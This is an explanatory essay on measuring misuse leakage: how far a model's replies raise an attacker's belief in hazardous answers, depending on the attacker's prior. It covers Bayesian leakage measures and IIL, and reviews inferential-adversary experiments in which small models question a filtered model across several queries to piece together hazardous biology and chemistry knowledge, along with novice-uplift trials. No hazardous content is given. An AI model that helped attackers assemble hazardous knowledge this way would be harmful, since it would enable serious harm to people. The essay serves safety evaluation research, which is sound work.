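# Novice, expert and worst-case priors in estimates of misuse leakage

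## What misuse leakage measures and where the attacker's prior enters

Misuse leakage is how much a language model's responses improve an attacker's ability to answer a hazardous question. A question is hazardous if its correct answer would help someone do serious harm, for instance with a weapon or malicious software. Developers train their models to refuse such questions and add filters that block suspect prompts and replies, and misuse leakage measures how much help still gets through.

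A misuse leakage figure compares what an attacker believes before and after reading the responses, so it depends on the attacker's starting beliefs as well as on the responses. The same reply may teach a beginner a great deal and a trained specialist almost nothing. Anyone who publishes a leakage figure has therefore assumed a particular attacker, whether or not they say so.

### Why judging one response at a time falls short

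Most safety tests check only whether the model produced something it should have withheld. The usual statistic is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker obtains a forbidden output. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls the attacker in this kind of test a security adversary. Each prompt has a set of forbidden outputs. The attacker scores 1 if the model's output is in that set and 0 otherwise, and the model counts as secure only if the score is 0 for every prompt and every output. This definition is convenient because a tester who has the list of forbidden outputs can check the result without knowing anything about the attacker.

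The security score fails when the attacker doesn't need a forbidden output. Suppose a hazardous question has four possible answers, A to D, and A is correct. The model refuses to answer it but answers two ordinary textbook questions, and one reply happens to rule out B while the other rules out C. Both replies have many legitimate readers, and neither is on any list of forbidden outputs. Yet an attacker who began with no idea of the answer now has only two candidates left, and the security score is still 0.

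Glukhov and colleagues define an inferential adversary as an attacker who wants knowledge and does not care which outputs supply it. This attacker can succeed to varying degrees, so the tester has to measure how far all the replies together moved the attacker's beliefs towards the hazardous answer. That requires knowing the attacker's prior beliefs.

Privacy researchers faced a similar problem. As Glukhov and colleagues recount, data holders first tried to protect people by deleting names and other identifiers from datasets, but outsiders could still identify individuals by combining the remaining attributes with background information. Researchers later developed differential privacy, a mathematical framework that adds controlled noise to released results so that no single person's record changes them much. It limits the extra risk that a release creates for a person, and the proposal to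 measure misuse leakage borrows that idea.

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, rejects using a single score to represent risk. A high refusal rate can hide danger, because the model may still give usable content on the few queries it answers. A knowledge test can overstate risk, since a model may know hazardous facts but refuse to state them. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for scientific safety risks, extracts up to ten technical claims from a response and grades how easily a reader could find each one in public sources. It separately grades how hard it would be to combine those scattered sources into the form the response gives them, so a reviewer may rate a response as high-risk even if every claim in it is public.

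*WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of models as tools for finding information, comes closest to a plain-language definition of leakage. Its rubric for dual-use content gives a response zero if a harmful actor is "measurably closer to their goal" after reading it than before. This is the right comparison, but the rubric doesn't specify who the actor is. Two graders could apply it faithfully to the same response and disagree because one pictures a first-year student and the other a professor.

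### Baseline, prior and posterior

The baseline is what the attacker could do without the model under test, given stated tools such as a search engine. The idea entered the debate on AI misuse largely through the phrase "marginal risk". Kapoor, Bommasani and others (2024) asked how much risk open foundation models (large general-purpose models that anyone can download) add beyond that of existing technologies. For several kinds of misuse, they found the research insufficient to answer this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) likewise has analysts first estimate the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimate what the models add.

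Those works deal with the risk of whole scenarios. Misuse leakage narrows the comparison to one attacker facing one question. The prior is the set of probabilities the attacker assigns to the possible answers before seeing the model's responses, and the posterior is the set the same attacker assigns afterwards. The prior depends on the baseline, since a person who has spent an afternoon with a search engine holds different beliefs from the same person an hour into the problem with no tools. One person can therefore have several priors, depending on which resources the evaluator allows.

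The attacker gets from prior to posterior with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities from evidence. For each candidate answer, the attacker multiplies the prior probability by the probability of seeing these responses if that answer were true, then rescales the results to sum to one. In the four-option case above, a beginner starts with 0.25 on each option. The two textbook replies reduce B and C to zero, and rescaling leaves 0.5 on A and 0.5 on D.

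The idea that leakage depends on the attacker's beliefs predates language models. *Belief in Information Flow* (Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, 2005) developed it for ordinary computer programs, using a password checker as an example. The password is A, B or C. A usually reliable informant has told the attacker that it is A, so the attacker assigns probability 0.98 to A and 0.01 to each of the others, and tries A. If the password is A, the attacker's belief in it rises from 0.98 to 1, and the program has leaked 0.03 bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If the password is C, the attempt fails, the attacker's belief in C rises from 0.01 to 0.5, and the program has leaked 5.64 bits. The program and the guess are the same in both cases, so the leaks differ because the attacker's initial belief was accurate in the first case and inaccurate in the second.

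The leak exceeds five bits, even though two bits are enough to store a password with three possible values, because Clarkson and colleagues measure how much closer the attacker has come to the truth, and this attacker started far from it. Earlier researchers had measured the fall in the attacker's uncertainty instead. On that measure the leak from the failed attempt is negative, because the attacker goes from near-certainty about A to an even split between B and C, which raises uncertainty by 0.84 bits. Clarkson and colleagues' measure can also be negative, but only when an output pushes the attacker away from the truth, which they call misinformation.

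Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, attribute the problem to using one distribution for two purposes. The attacker's belief guides the attacker's guesses, and analysts have also used it as the standard for judging those guesses. In a single run of a system, that belief can differ from the best available knowledge of the truth, so they recommend scoring the attacker against the latter. Evaluators of hazardous questions have the answer key, so they can look directly at the probability the attacker gives to the correct answer.

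### Impermissible information leakage

Let p₀ and p₁ be the attacker's prior and posterior probabilities on the correct hazardous answer. Glukhov and colleagues reject two simpler measures before settling on their own.

The simplest measure would be accuracy, meaning whether the attacker's best guess changed from wrong to right. This ignores changes in confidence. If an attacker's belief in the correct answer rises from 0.55 to 0.99, the best guess was already right, so accuracy does not change, although the difference would matter a good deal to someone about to act on the answer.

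The next candidate is the log ratio, log(p₁/p₀), usually called pointwise mutual information, which Clarkson and colleagues computed for the password. It responds to every change in confidence, but it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, so both score about 2.20 with natural logarithms. Yet the first attacker ends up nearly sure of the hazardous answer, while the second still thinks it less than one per cent likely.

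Glukhov and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the final belief. The result is impermissible information leakage, or IIL:

IIL = p₁ log(p₁ / p₀)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, equal to about 1.44 bits. The rise to 0.9 now scores 1.98 nats and the rise to 0.009 scores 0.02, a hundredfold difference. The weight reflects a judgement that a belief too weak to act on should count for little in measuring harm. That seems right for an attacker who gets one serious attempt, but less obviously so for one who can easily test hundreds of candidates and might benefit from a ninefold higher probability on the correct one.

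When a question has many harmful answers, the general definition sums the same expression over all of them. Models generate text partly at random, so the same prompts can produce different replies, and expected IIL averages over the possible replies. The plain formula describes one conversation that has already taken place, so the expected version suits a developer deciding whether to release a model.

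Mutual information is the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Like IIL, it averages over replies, but it sums over every possible answer, including harmless wrong ones. If the model fully convinces an attacker of a harmless wrong answer, that can therefore add a lot to mutual information, whereas IIL counts only belief in the hazardous answer.

Because of the weight, IIL scores for several innocent replies don't sum to the score for the whole conversation. Unweighted log ratios do, since Clarkson and colleagues prove that if each posterior becomes the prior for the next interaction, the separate leaks sum to the total. Suppose one reply raises an attacker's belief from 0.25 to 0.50 and a second raises it from 0.50 to 0.95. Under IIL, the replies scored separately leak 0.35 and 0.61 nats, or 0.96 together, while the same conversation scored from start to finish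 leaks 1.27. An evaluator who resets the prior after each reply will understate what the attacker gained, so p₀ has to be the attacker's belief before the first reply.

### Two attackers who end in the same place

In a hypothetical example that isolates the effect of the prior, a novice and an expert attacker face the same four-option question. Before consulting the model, the novice has no idea and assigns a probability of 0.25 to the correct answer, while the expert is already fairly sure and assigns 0.90. After consulting it, both assign 0.95.

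| Attacker (illustration) | Prior p₀ | Posterior p₁ | Log ratio, nats | IIL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.34 | 1.27 |
| Expert | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The novice's figure is about 25 times the expert's. Both have the same final belief and therefore the same weight, so the whole gap comes from p₀. Both can now answer the question equally well, so the expert's lower figure doesn't mean the expert is less dangerous. IIL measures what the model contributed, and the expert already knew most of the answer. The example also sets the same final belief for both, whereas two real attackers who read identical replies would usually end up with different beliefs.

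Evaluators cannot simply look up an attacker's prior. In the experiments of Glukhov and colleagues, the attackers were themselves language models, so a tester could read each prior off the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options. Even so, they found it hard to say which attacking model was the most effective, partly because the models started from different probabilities. They also left out questions on which an attacking model initially gave one option a probability of roughly 0.97 or higher. This is a reasonable way to remove outliers, but it means their averages cover only cases in which the attacker was not already almost certain of an answer.

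A human attacker's prior can't be read directly, so anyone estimating leakage has to assume one and state it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) gives a full statement of this kind, though it concerns secrets held in a model's private context rather than hazardous knowledge. Its adversary knows the model and the distribution from which the secret context is drawn, and sees only the text that an ordinary user would see. From this, a reader can tell which attackers the results cover and for which attackers they might understate leakage.

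An evaluator can state the attacker's assumed prior and still get it wrong. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy*, observe that an agency releasing statistics generally does not know what its adversaries already believe. A model developer knows no more about its users. Glukhov and colleagues define their safety guarantee over a collection of priors, written Φ, and bound the largest expected leakage in it, which makes the model somewhat less useful to ordinary users. But someone still has to decide which attackers belong in the collection. The same final belief can give a leakage of 1.27 nats or 0.05 nats, depending on the prior, so the evaluator has to decide whose prior to use before reporting a figure.

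## How measured leakage changes as the attacker's prior changes

The novice and the expert in the earlier example both finished with a belief of 0.95, but the novice must have received much stronger evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the novice's move from 0.25 to 0.95 requires replies that are 57 times more likely if the hazardous answer is true than if it is false, while the expert's move from 0.90 requires replies that are only about twice as likely. A developer releases the same model to both, so a fairer comparison gives every attacker the same evidence and lets the final beliefs differ.

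### The same evidence for every attacker

The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times likelier it is if the hazardous answer is true than if it is false. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, written L here. An attacker who follows Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds on the hazardous answer by L. In terms of probabilities:

p₁ = L p₀ / (1 + (L − 1) p₀)

Suppose a model gives a reply with a strength of 10. An attacker who starts at 0.25 has odds of 1 to 3. The reply turns these into odds of 10 to 3, which is a probability of 0.77. Putting the same formula into the definition of IIL gives leakage as a function of the prior alone:

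IIL = [10p₀ / (1 + 9p₀)] × ln[10 / (1 + 9p₀)]

The table shows this calculation for seven attackers who all read that one reply. It also shows the log ratio and the gain in probability, p₁ − p₀.

| Prior p₀ | Posterior p₁ | Log ratio, nats | Gain in probability | IIL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 2.294 | 0.009 | 0.023 |
| 0.01 | 0.092 | 2.216 | 0.082 | 0.203 |
| 0.05 | 0.345 | 1.931 | 0.295 | 0.666 |
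| 0.16 | 0.656 | 1.411 | 0.496 | 0.925 |
| 0.25 | 0.769 | 1.124 | 0.519 | 0.865 |
| 0.50 | 0.909 | 0.598 | 0.409 | 0.543 |
| 0.90 | 0.989 | 0.094 | 0.089 | 0.093 |

IIL is small when the attacker's prior is very low or very high. The attacker who starts at 0.001 becomes almost ten times more confident but still gives the hazardous answer only a 1% chance, so the weight p₁ reduces the score to 0.02 nats. The attacker who starts at 0.90 ends up nearly certain but had little left to learn, so the log ratio is small and the score is 0.09 nats. Scores are largest for attackers in between, who start out doubtful and finish with a belief they might act on.

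### Where the peak comes from

IIL peaks at about 0.93 nats, near a prior of 0.16. To find the peak exactly, let u = 1 + 9p₀, which runs from 1 to 10 as the prior runs from 0 to 1. The posterior is then (10/9)(1 − 1/u) and the log ratio is ln 10 − ln u. IIL is the product of the two. As u grows, the posterior rises and the log ratio falls, and the product peaks where the two effects cancel:

(ln 10 − ln u) / u² = (1 − 1/u) / u

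Multiplying both sides by u² and rearranging gives

u + ln u = 1 + ln 10 ≈ 3.303

The left side always increases with u, so there is exactly one solution, u ≈ 2.419, which corresponds to a prior of 0.158. At that prior, the posterior is 0.652 and the log ratio is 1.419, so their product is 0.925.

The same steps work for any strength L above 1, with L in place of 10 and p₀ = (u − 1)/(L − 1). Evidence with a strength of 2 leaks most to an attacker with a prior of 0.37, who scores 0.20 nats. At a strength of 100, the peak is at a prior of 0.03, with a score of 2.44 nats. So as a model's replies become more informative, the attackers who gain most from them are those who know less.

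This matters because attackers can ask more than once. Suppose an attacker with a prior of 0.001 collects several replies, each with a strength of 10 regardless of what the others contained, so that their strengths multiply. The IIL is 0.02 nats after one reply, 0.41 after two and 3.11 after three, when the attacker's belief reaches 0.50. For an expert who starts at 0.90, the IIL is 0.09 after one reply and only 0.11 after three. A very low score for an ignorant attacker after one reply is therefore weak evidence that a longer conversation would leak little.

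The expert's score stops growing because no belief can exceed 1, which limits IIL to −ln p₀. The limit is 0.11 nats for a prior of 0.90, 1.39 for a prior of 0.25 and 6.91 for a prior of 0.001. In *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022) prove a limit of the same form for their own measure, which takes the largest log ratio that a single output produces across all possible values of a secret. Their limit depends on the prior probability of the secret's least likely value. IIL can therefore be highest for an attacker who starts with little belief in the truth, although a given reply may raise that belief only slightly.

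### Three measures, three most-affected attackers

The log ratio and IIL are highest for different attackers. With a strength of 10, the log ratio equals ln 10 − ln(1 + 9p₀), which falls steadily as the prior p₀ rises. It is therefore always highest for the most ignorant attacker, and it approaches 2.30 nats as the prior approaches zero.

Saeidian and colleagues' work contains the same curve. They consider a yes-or-no secret sent through a noisy channel that flips it with a fixed probability. With the noise held constant, they find that leakage rises as one of the two values becomes rarer. If the channel flips the value one time in eleven, each output has a strength of exactly 10, and their formula becomes the log ratio in the table, where p₀ is the prior on the rarer value.

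The gain in probability, p₁ − p₀, peaks at an intermediate prior, as IIL does, but at a somewhat higher one. The gain grows with the prior as long as the slope of p₁, 10/(1 + 9p₀)², is greater than 1. The slope falls to 1 when 1 + 9p₀ equals the square root of 10, so the gain is largest at a prior of 0.24, where the reply raises the attacker's probability to 0.76.

Researchers who study leaks from computer systems have also argued over whether to measure a leak by the ratio of an attacker's chances of success before and after it or by the difference between them. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) compares the two measures. In one of its examples, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁷⁰⁰. The ratio is enormous, but the attacker still has almost no chance of succeeding. If the difference represents the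 money the attacker expects to gain from the leak, the attacker can compare it with the cost of the attack.

The difference also has critics, including Alvim and colleagues, who note that a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 seems far more significant than one from 0.4 to 0.7, though both add 0.3. They suggest, as a rough rule, that a leak is significant only if the ratio and the difference are both large. IIL behaves much like that rule, giving 3.78 nats for the first rise and 0.39 for the second.

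Whether that is an advantage depends on what the figure is for. A developer may want to know how much expected harm a model adds. If each attacker makes one attempt and does the same damage when the answer is right, the two rises are equally bad, because each adds 0.3 to the chance of a successful attack. The gain in probability shows this directly, while IIL would make the first rise look almost ten times worse. IIL makes more sense as a measure of how much of the attacker's final knowledge came from the model, which was almost all of it in the first case and less than half in the second.

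The differences between the measures matter little when an evaluator compares two conversations with a single attacker. For a fixed prior, all three measures rise with the final belief, as long as neither conversation drives that belief far below where it started, so they put the two conversations in the same order. Alvim and colleagues show that the ratio and the difference also always rank two whole systems the same way by how much they leak to a given attacker. The measures can give different orders when an evaluator compares different attackers, as claims about novices and experts do.

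Whether novices gain more than experts, as is commonly claimed, depends on the novice's prior and the measure used. For a reply with a strength of 10, a novice with a prior of 0.25 gains more than an expert with a prior of 0.90 on all three measures (log ratio, IIL and gain in probability), and the novice's IIL is about nine times the expert's. If the novice's prior is 0.001 instead, the novice's log ratio is 24 times the expert's, but the novice's IIL is only a quarter of the expert's and the novice's gain in probability is a tenth of the expert's. The novice's IIL is lower than the expert's when the novice's prior is below about 0.0043, or roughly one chance in 230.

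The format of a test can determine whether a novice's prior is above or below that threshold. A multiple-choice question with four options gives someone who knows nothing a prior of 0.25, close to the peak for both IIL and the gain in probability. On an open question with thousands of conceivable answers, the same person might start far below 0.0043, and the same reply would then register as almost no leakage. Multiple-choice results alone are therefore weak evidence about leakage to novices who have to find the answer without a list of options.

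### When two attackers read the same reply differently

So far we have assumed that every attacker reads the reply as evidence with a strength of 10. This assumption is convenient but often false, because the strength depends on how likely the reader thinks the reply would be if the hazardous answer were true, and how likely if it were false. Two readers can disagree about both.

One reason is that "false" covers several wrong answers, and attackers may favour different ones. In the password checker example of Clarkson and colleagues, the password is C, and the attacker tries A and fails. An attacker who thinks A, B and C equally likely would expect to fail half the time if the password were not C, so the failure has a strength of 2. The misinformed attacker, who gave A a probability of 0.98, would expect to fail only about one time in a hundred if the password were not C, so the same failure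 has a strength of 99. Both end up with a belief of 0.5 in C, but the leak is 0.58 bits for the first attacker and 5.64 bits for the misinformed one.

*Refining a Quantitative Information Flow Metric* (2012) raises the question of where the information comes from when the log ratio exceeds the size of the secret. The comparison suggests that it comes from the attacker's prior beliefs, since the program sent both attackers the same one-word refusal and it surprised only the one who had been confident about A. In *Reconciling Belief and Vulnerability in Information Flow*, Hamadou, Sassone and Palamidessi took another approach and built possibly mistaken beliefs into a measure based on the attacker's chance of guessing the secret. For hazardous questions, a prior on the correct answer doesn't fully describe an attacker. The evaluator also needs to know which wrong answers the attacker finds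 plausible, because the single curve above holds only if the reply is equally likely under every wrong answer.

Background knowledge can raise or lower the leakage from the same output. Saeidian and colleagues give an example with a yes-or-no secret, where both values start out equally likely. One output leaks 0.18 nats to an attacker who knows nothing else. If the attacker sees a separate clue first, the same output leaks 0.11 nats for one value of the clue and 0.22 for the other. The clue changes both the attacker's prior and how likely the output is under each value of the secret.

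This second effect could be large when the reply is technical. Suppose a model gives a correct but dense reply to a textbook question. A specialist sees that the reply would be very surprising if the hazardous answer were false, while a beginner cannot follow it and finds it nearly as plausible either way. In a hypothetical example, the beginner starts at 0.25 and reads the reply as evidence with a strength of 1.5. The specialist, who has not settled the question, starts at 0.40 and reads it with a strength of 20. The beginner ends at 0.33 with an IIL of 0.10 nats, and the specialist ends at 0.93 with an IIL of 0.79 nats, about eight times the leakage despite the higher prior.

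On the fixed-evidence curve, with a strength of 10 for both, the order would be reversed, and the beginner would score 0.86 nats and the specialist 0.68. An evaluator who lowers the prior to represent a novice but doesn't change the strength of the evidence implicitly assumes that the novice can interpret the answer as well as a specialist. This assumption may be nearly right when a model explains its answers well and the user can ask for a simpler version. It is less plausible when the model gives a single terse reply.

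### Belief, comprehension and questioning

People often use "prior knowledge" to mean three different things, which affect leakage in different ways. The first is the attacker's belief about the answer, which is the prior p₀. The second is skill at understanding responses, which determines how informative a given set of replies is to the attacker. The third is skill at asking questions, which determines what replies the attacker gets.

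An attacker's prior, skill at questioning a source and ability to follow a technical explanation often go together, but not always. Someone who heard the correct answer from a friend may have a high prior on it without understanding why it is correct. A good researcher from another field may have both skills but no idea of the answer. If an evaluator calls the first person an expert and the second a novice because of their priors, the measured leakage could differ from what those labels lead people to expect.

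A bad question can reduce leakage to nothing. Glukhov and colleagues examined cases in which their attacking models gained little information, and traced many of these failures to the questions, which often left out the context needed for an answer. In one case, the attacking model's question about the contents of a computer program did not include the program, and the target model's reply was that no code was visible. Such a reply is equally likely whichever answer is correct, so it has a strength of 1 and leaks nothing, whatever the attacker's prior.

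In one reported success, the attacking model began with a probability of 0.10 on the correct answer and 0.84 on a wrong one. After its questions, it assigned the correct answer a probability of 0.985, an IIL of 2.25 nats. Under Bayes' rule, that shift would take evidence with a strength of about 590. A different way of questioning ended with a probability of 0.80 on the same answer. Had that attempt also started from 0.10, its IIL would be 1.66 nats and the implied strength 36. These are single examples, but they show how much the choice of questions might matter even when the prior stays the same.

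Human users have similar trouble. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the best help available. In a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), participants who used models more did not perform better. Neither result separates poor questioning from a failure to understand or trust a good reply, but both make it risky to treat a human novice as a perfect Bayesian reader with a low prior.

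### Two attacking models on the same questions

An experiment in the October 2024 version of *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Glukhov and colleagues used two small language models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as attackers. Each could send up to six queries per attempt to the same larger model, which was protected by safety filters. The test questions came from a public multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The researchers selected 35 biology questions that a safety filter had classed as unsafe and ran each attack five times per question.

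On biology questions, average IIL was 0.95 (standard error 0.22) for the Mistral attacker and 0.59 (standard error 0.09) for the Llama attacker, so the same target appeared to leak about 60% more biology knowledge to the Mistral attacker. The gap was smaller on 64 chemistry questions, at 0.48 against 0.38.

If the two biology estimates were independent, the gap of 0.36 between them would have a standard error of about 0.24, which is too large to rule out chance. The 2025 version used larger question sets and three attacking models, and the Mistral model again generally appeared the most effective. The ordering is therefore probably real, though it is harder to say what it means.

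Either a difference in priors or a difference in skill could produce these figures on its own. Suppose the replies had a strength of about 12.7 for both attackers. An attacker with a prior of 0.25 would have an IIL of 0.95 nats, and one with a prior of 0.49 would have an IIL of 0.59. In that case, the Llama model's IIL was lower because its prior was higher. Now suppose both attackers had a prior of 0.25, but the Llama model obtained evidence with a strength of only 5.2, against 12.7 for the other, because it was worse at writing questions or interpreting replies. The IILs would again be 0.59 and 0.95. These calculations treat each published average as if it came from a single typical question.

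The two attackers' averages may also cover different questions, because each average leaves out the questions on which that attacker was already nearly certain. Only the Llama attacker had been through safety training, which might have made it a more cautious interrogator. Its conversations triggered the filters about 0.03 times per biology attack, compared with 0.34 for the Mistral attacker. Such caution would lower measured leakage for reasons unrelated to the attacker's prior.

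The 2025 version also reports that attackers gained less on questions where they had started out more uncertain. This doesn't settle whether ignorant attackers gain most, because the researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which depends on how evenly an attacker spreads its belief over the options and not on which option is correct. The attacker that began with a probability of 0.84 on a wrong answer had fairly low entropy and then learned a great deal. Questions that leave a model uncertain may also be harder to ask about and understand, and the researchers themselves used entropy as a rough measure of difficulty. The correlation therefore does not separate the three kinds of prior knowledge.

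To compare the attackers' comprehension, an evaluator could give both the same finished transcript, on questions where they start with similar probabilities. To compare their questioning, the evaluator could have one reader judge the transcripts that each attacker produced. Even without new experiments, evaluators could publish p₀ and p₁ for every question alongside the average IIL. Readers could then calculate the implied strength of the evidence and see whether an attacker scored low because it already knew the answer or because it learned little from the replies.

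## The novice prior: what a beginner can already do

The novice prior is the set of beliefs held by an attacker with little or no training in the field. To define it fully, the evaluator must also specify which tools the attacker may use. People use the word "novice" for at least four different attackers. A uniform guesser knows nothing and considers every possible answer equally likely. A misinformed beginner favours a wrong answer and so rates the correct one below chance. A third attacker has already searched the internet, and a fourth has already asked other AI models.

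### Four beginners, one answer

Suppose all four face the four-option question from the earlier examples, and a model's replies leave each with a belief of 0.95 in the correct answer. The uniform guesser's prior of 0.25 follows from the number of options, and the other three priors in the table are hypothetical. The last two columns show what happens if all four instead read a single reply with a strength of 57, just enough to take the uniform guesser to 0.95.

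| Beginner (illustration) | Prior p₀ | IIL if final belief is 0.95, nats | Final belief after a reply of strength 57 | IIL after that reply, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed | 0.02 | 3.67 | 0.538 | 1.77 |
| Uniform guesser | 0.25 | 1.27 | 0.950 | 1.27 |
| Has a search engine | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.974 | 0.87 |
| Has other AI models | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.996 | 0.22 |

When the final belief is fixed at 0.95, leakage to the misinformed beginner is more than twenty times leakage to the beginner who has other AI models. Part of that gap comes from fixing the final belief, because moving someone from 0.02 to 0.95 takes a reply with a strength of about 930, roughly sixteen times what the uniform guesser needs. An evaluator who quotes 3.67 nats therefore assumes both a badly mistaken attacker and a model persuasive enough to reverse the mistake.

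The uniform guesser's prior is much lower on some biology benchmarks because they use multi-select questions, in which the test-taker marks every true statement in a list and is right only if the whole selection is right. A list of four statements allows 16 selections and a list of ten allows 1,024, so the prior falls from 0.0625 to about 0.001. At a final belief of 0.95, the leakage is 2.59 nats for the short list and 6.54 for the long one. Real beginners rarely guess this evenly, since most can rule out an obviously wrong option and many will choose a wrong one that sounds right.

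A small correction can leak a lot of information to a misinformed beginner, as it can to the misinformed attacker in the password example. Suppose the beginner gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.94 and each of the other three options 0.02. A reply that only rules out that wrong answer leaves this beginner and the uniform guesser with the same belief of one third in the correct answer, but it leaks 0.94 nats to the first and 0.10 to the second. The higher figure is a reasonable measure of the model's contribution, because without the correction the misinformed beginner would almost certainly have acted on the wrong answer and failed.

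Such beginners are probably common. Zhang and colleagues asked people working on hard biology questions how confident they were in their answers. Participants who had the internet but no language models averaged only about 35% accuracy when they said they were 100% confident.

Taken literally, total confidence in a wrong answer means a prior of zero on the correct one, so IIL has no finite value. The evaluator has to replace the zero with some small number. At a final belief of 0.95, a prior of 0.01 gives 4.33 nats and a prior of 0.001 gives 6.51. People who say they are certain don't reveal which prior is right, so leakage to a misinformed beginner depends heavily on the evaluator's guess.

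Most trials compare models with a search engine, but a beginner with only a search engine is becoming an unrealistic baseline because search engines now show AI-written summaries alongside their results. Zhang and colleagues had their control participants avoid these summaries, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* blocked them, along with other known AI tools, on the study's devices and network.

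A real beginner in late 2026 can easily use other AI models. The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute cites outside estimates that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. If a developer withheld a new model, a beginner could still get roughly what the best models offered half a year earlier.

In the illustration, searching takes the uniform guesser from 0.25 to 0.40, older models raise that to 0.80, and the new model raises it to 0.95. If we weight each step's log ratio by the final value of 0.95, the search engine contributes 0.45 nats, the older models 0.66 and the new model 0.16, for a total of 1.27. A trial that compares people who have several models with people who have none measures the last two contributions together, so it can't show how much any one new model added.

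### Measuring a beginner instead of imagining one

A human trial can measure what beginners can do, so researchers don't have to assume it. They give all the beginners the same tasks and internet access, but give only some of them language models. The results of the control group, which has no models, show what beginners can already do. The difference between the two groups' results is the uplift.

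A control group's score is the share of answers that were right, while a prior is one person's belief, so turning the score into a prior takes a further step. Suppose beginners get 5% of answers right without models and 17% with them. If every beginner gives the correct answer a probability of 0.05 beforehand and 0.17 afterwards, the leakage is 0.21 nats per person. But the same scores could arise if, out of 100 beginners, 5 knew the answer all along, the models moved another 12 from a belief of 0.001 to certainty, and the other 83 stayed at 0.001. The average leakage would then be 0.83 nats, about four times as much.

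The log-sum inequality guarantees that IIL calculated from people's averaged beliefs is no higher than the average of their individual IILs. Group scores therefore give a floor for average leakage. The floor is only approximate because a score records each person's best guess and not the belief they placed in other answers.

### Beginners answering hard questions

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a trial of eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks that people could do entirely at a computer. Ten participants from non-STEM backgrounds, such as English and philosophy, answered the multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. Another 47 participants with STEM backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks, typically one each, with or without models. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini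 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all from 2025.

Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of a right answer that controls had (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This headline result is reported as "4.16 times as accurate", but accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high.

An odds ratio is the same kind of number as the strength of evidence, L. If every participant had started with the same belief in the correct answer, and scores matched beliefs, hours of access to several models would have had the same effect as one reply with a strength of about 4, far below the 57 in the illustration. This figure is an average, and it would look the same if some participants had learned nearly everything from the models and others nothing.

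The gains varied considerably between tasks. Participants averaged 0.051 without models and 0.277 with them on a virology test, and 0.104 and 0.413 on a test about human pathogens. Both tests use multi-select questions. If each question lists four to ten statements, as Zhang and colleagues describe, guessing uniformly at random would score between 0.001 and 0.06. Participants without models beat chance on the pathogen test, but their virology score might be little better than guessing.

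On one long task the uplift disappeared, with average scores of 0.582 without models and 0.534 with them. The researchers had given both groups the published paper behind the task, and they suspect that this turned a search problem into a reading problem. The result is shaky because they mistakenly left a required section out of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help. Still, their explanation fits the idea of a baseline, because a model has less to add once the control group has the key source.

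Participants recorded their best guess at regular intervals. Scores for the controls, who used a search engine, stayed largely flat over time, while scores for participants with models kept improving on most tasks. For questions this hard, the search-engine prior may not depend much on how many hours the evaluator allows.

The models may have helped mainly by correcting mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had language models grade the written responses without information about which group wrote each one. From these grades, they estimated that access to models raised the frequency of major error corrections by 37 percentage points, with a wide interval of 6 to 67. Access made no significant difference to how often people did their own research or worked out their own explanations. If the errors were the participants' own, many of these beginners were closer to the misinformed beginner than to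 the uniform guesser.

For four of the benchmarks, the researchers also had scores from experts who could use the internet but no models. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four, including the virology test (0.277 against 0.222) and the pathogen test (0.413 against 0.310). The experts scored higher on a molecular biology test (0.325 against 0.253). The novices had an advantage in time, with up to 90 minutes for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30. The results are good evidence that a beginner with models and plenty of time can form beliefs as accurate as those of an expert working quickly without them.

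The written and multiple-choice results come from many answers but only ten people. Some participants across the two groups had tested language models or written prompts for them, so they may have been novices in biology but not in prompting. About 90% of participants with access to models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. Someone who knew as little biology but lacked that experience with models might have gained less.

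### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, also from February 2026, reports an eight-week trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks in a real laboratory. Three of the tasks made up the core workflow. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block hazardous exchanges switched off.

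Four of the 77 participants with models completed the workflow (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and the researchers calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

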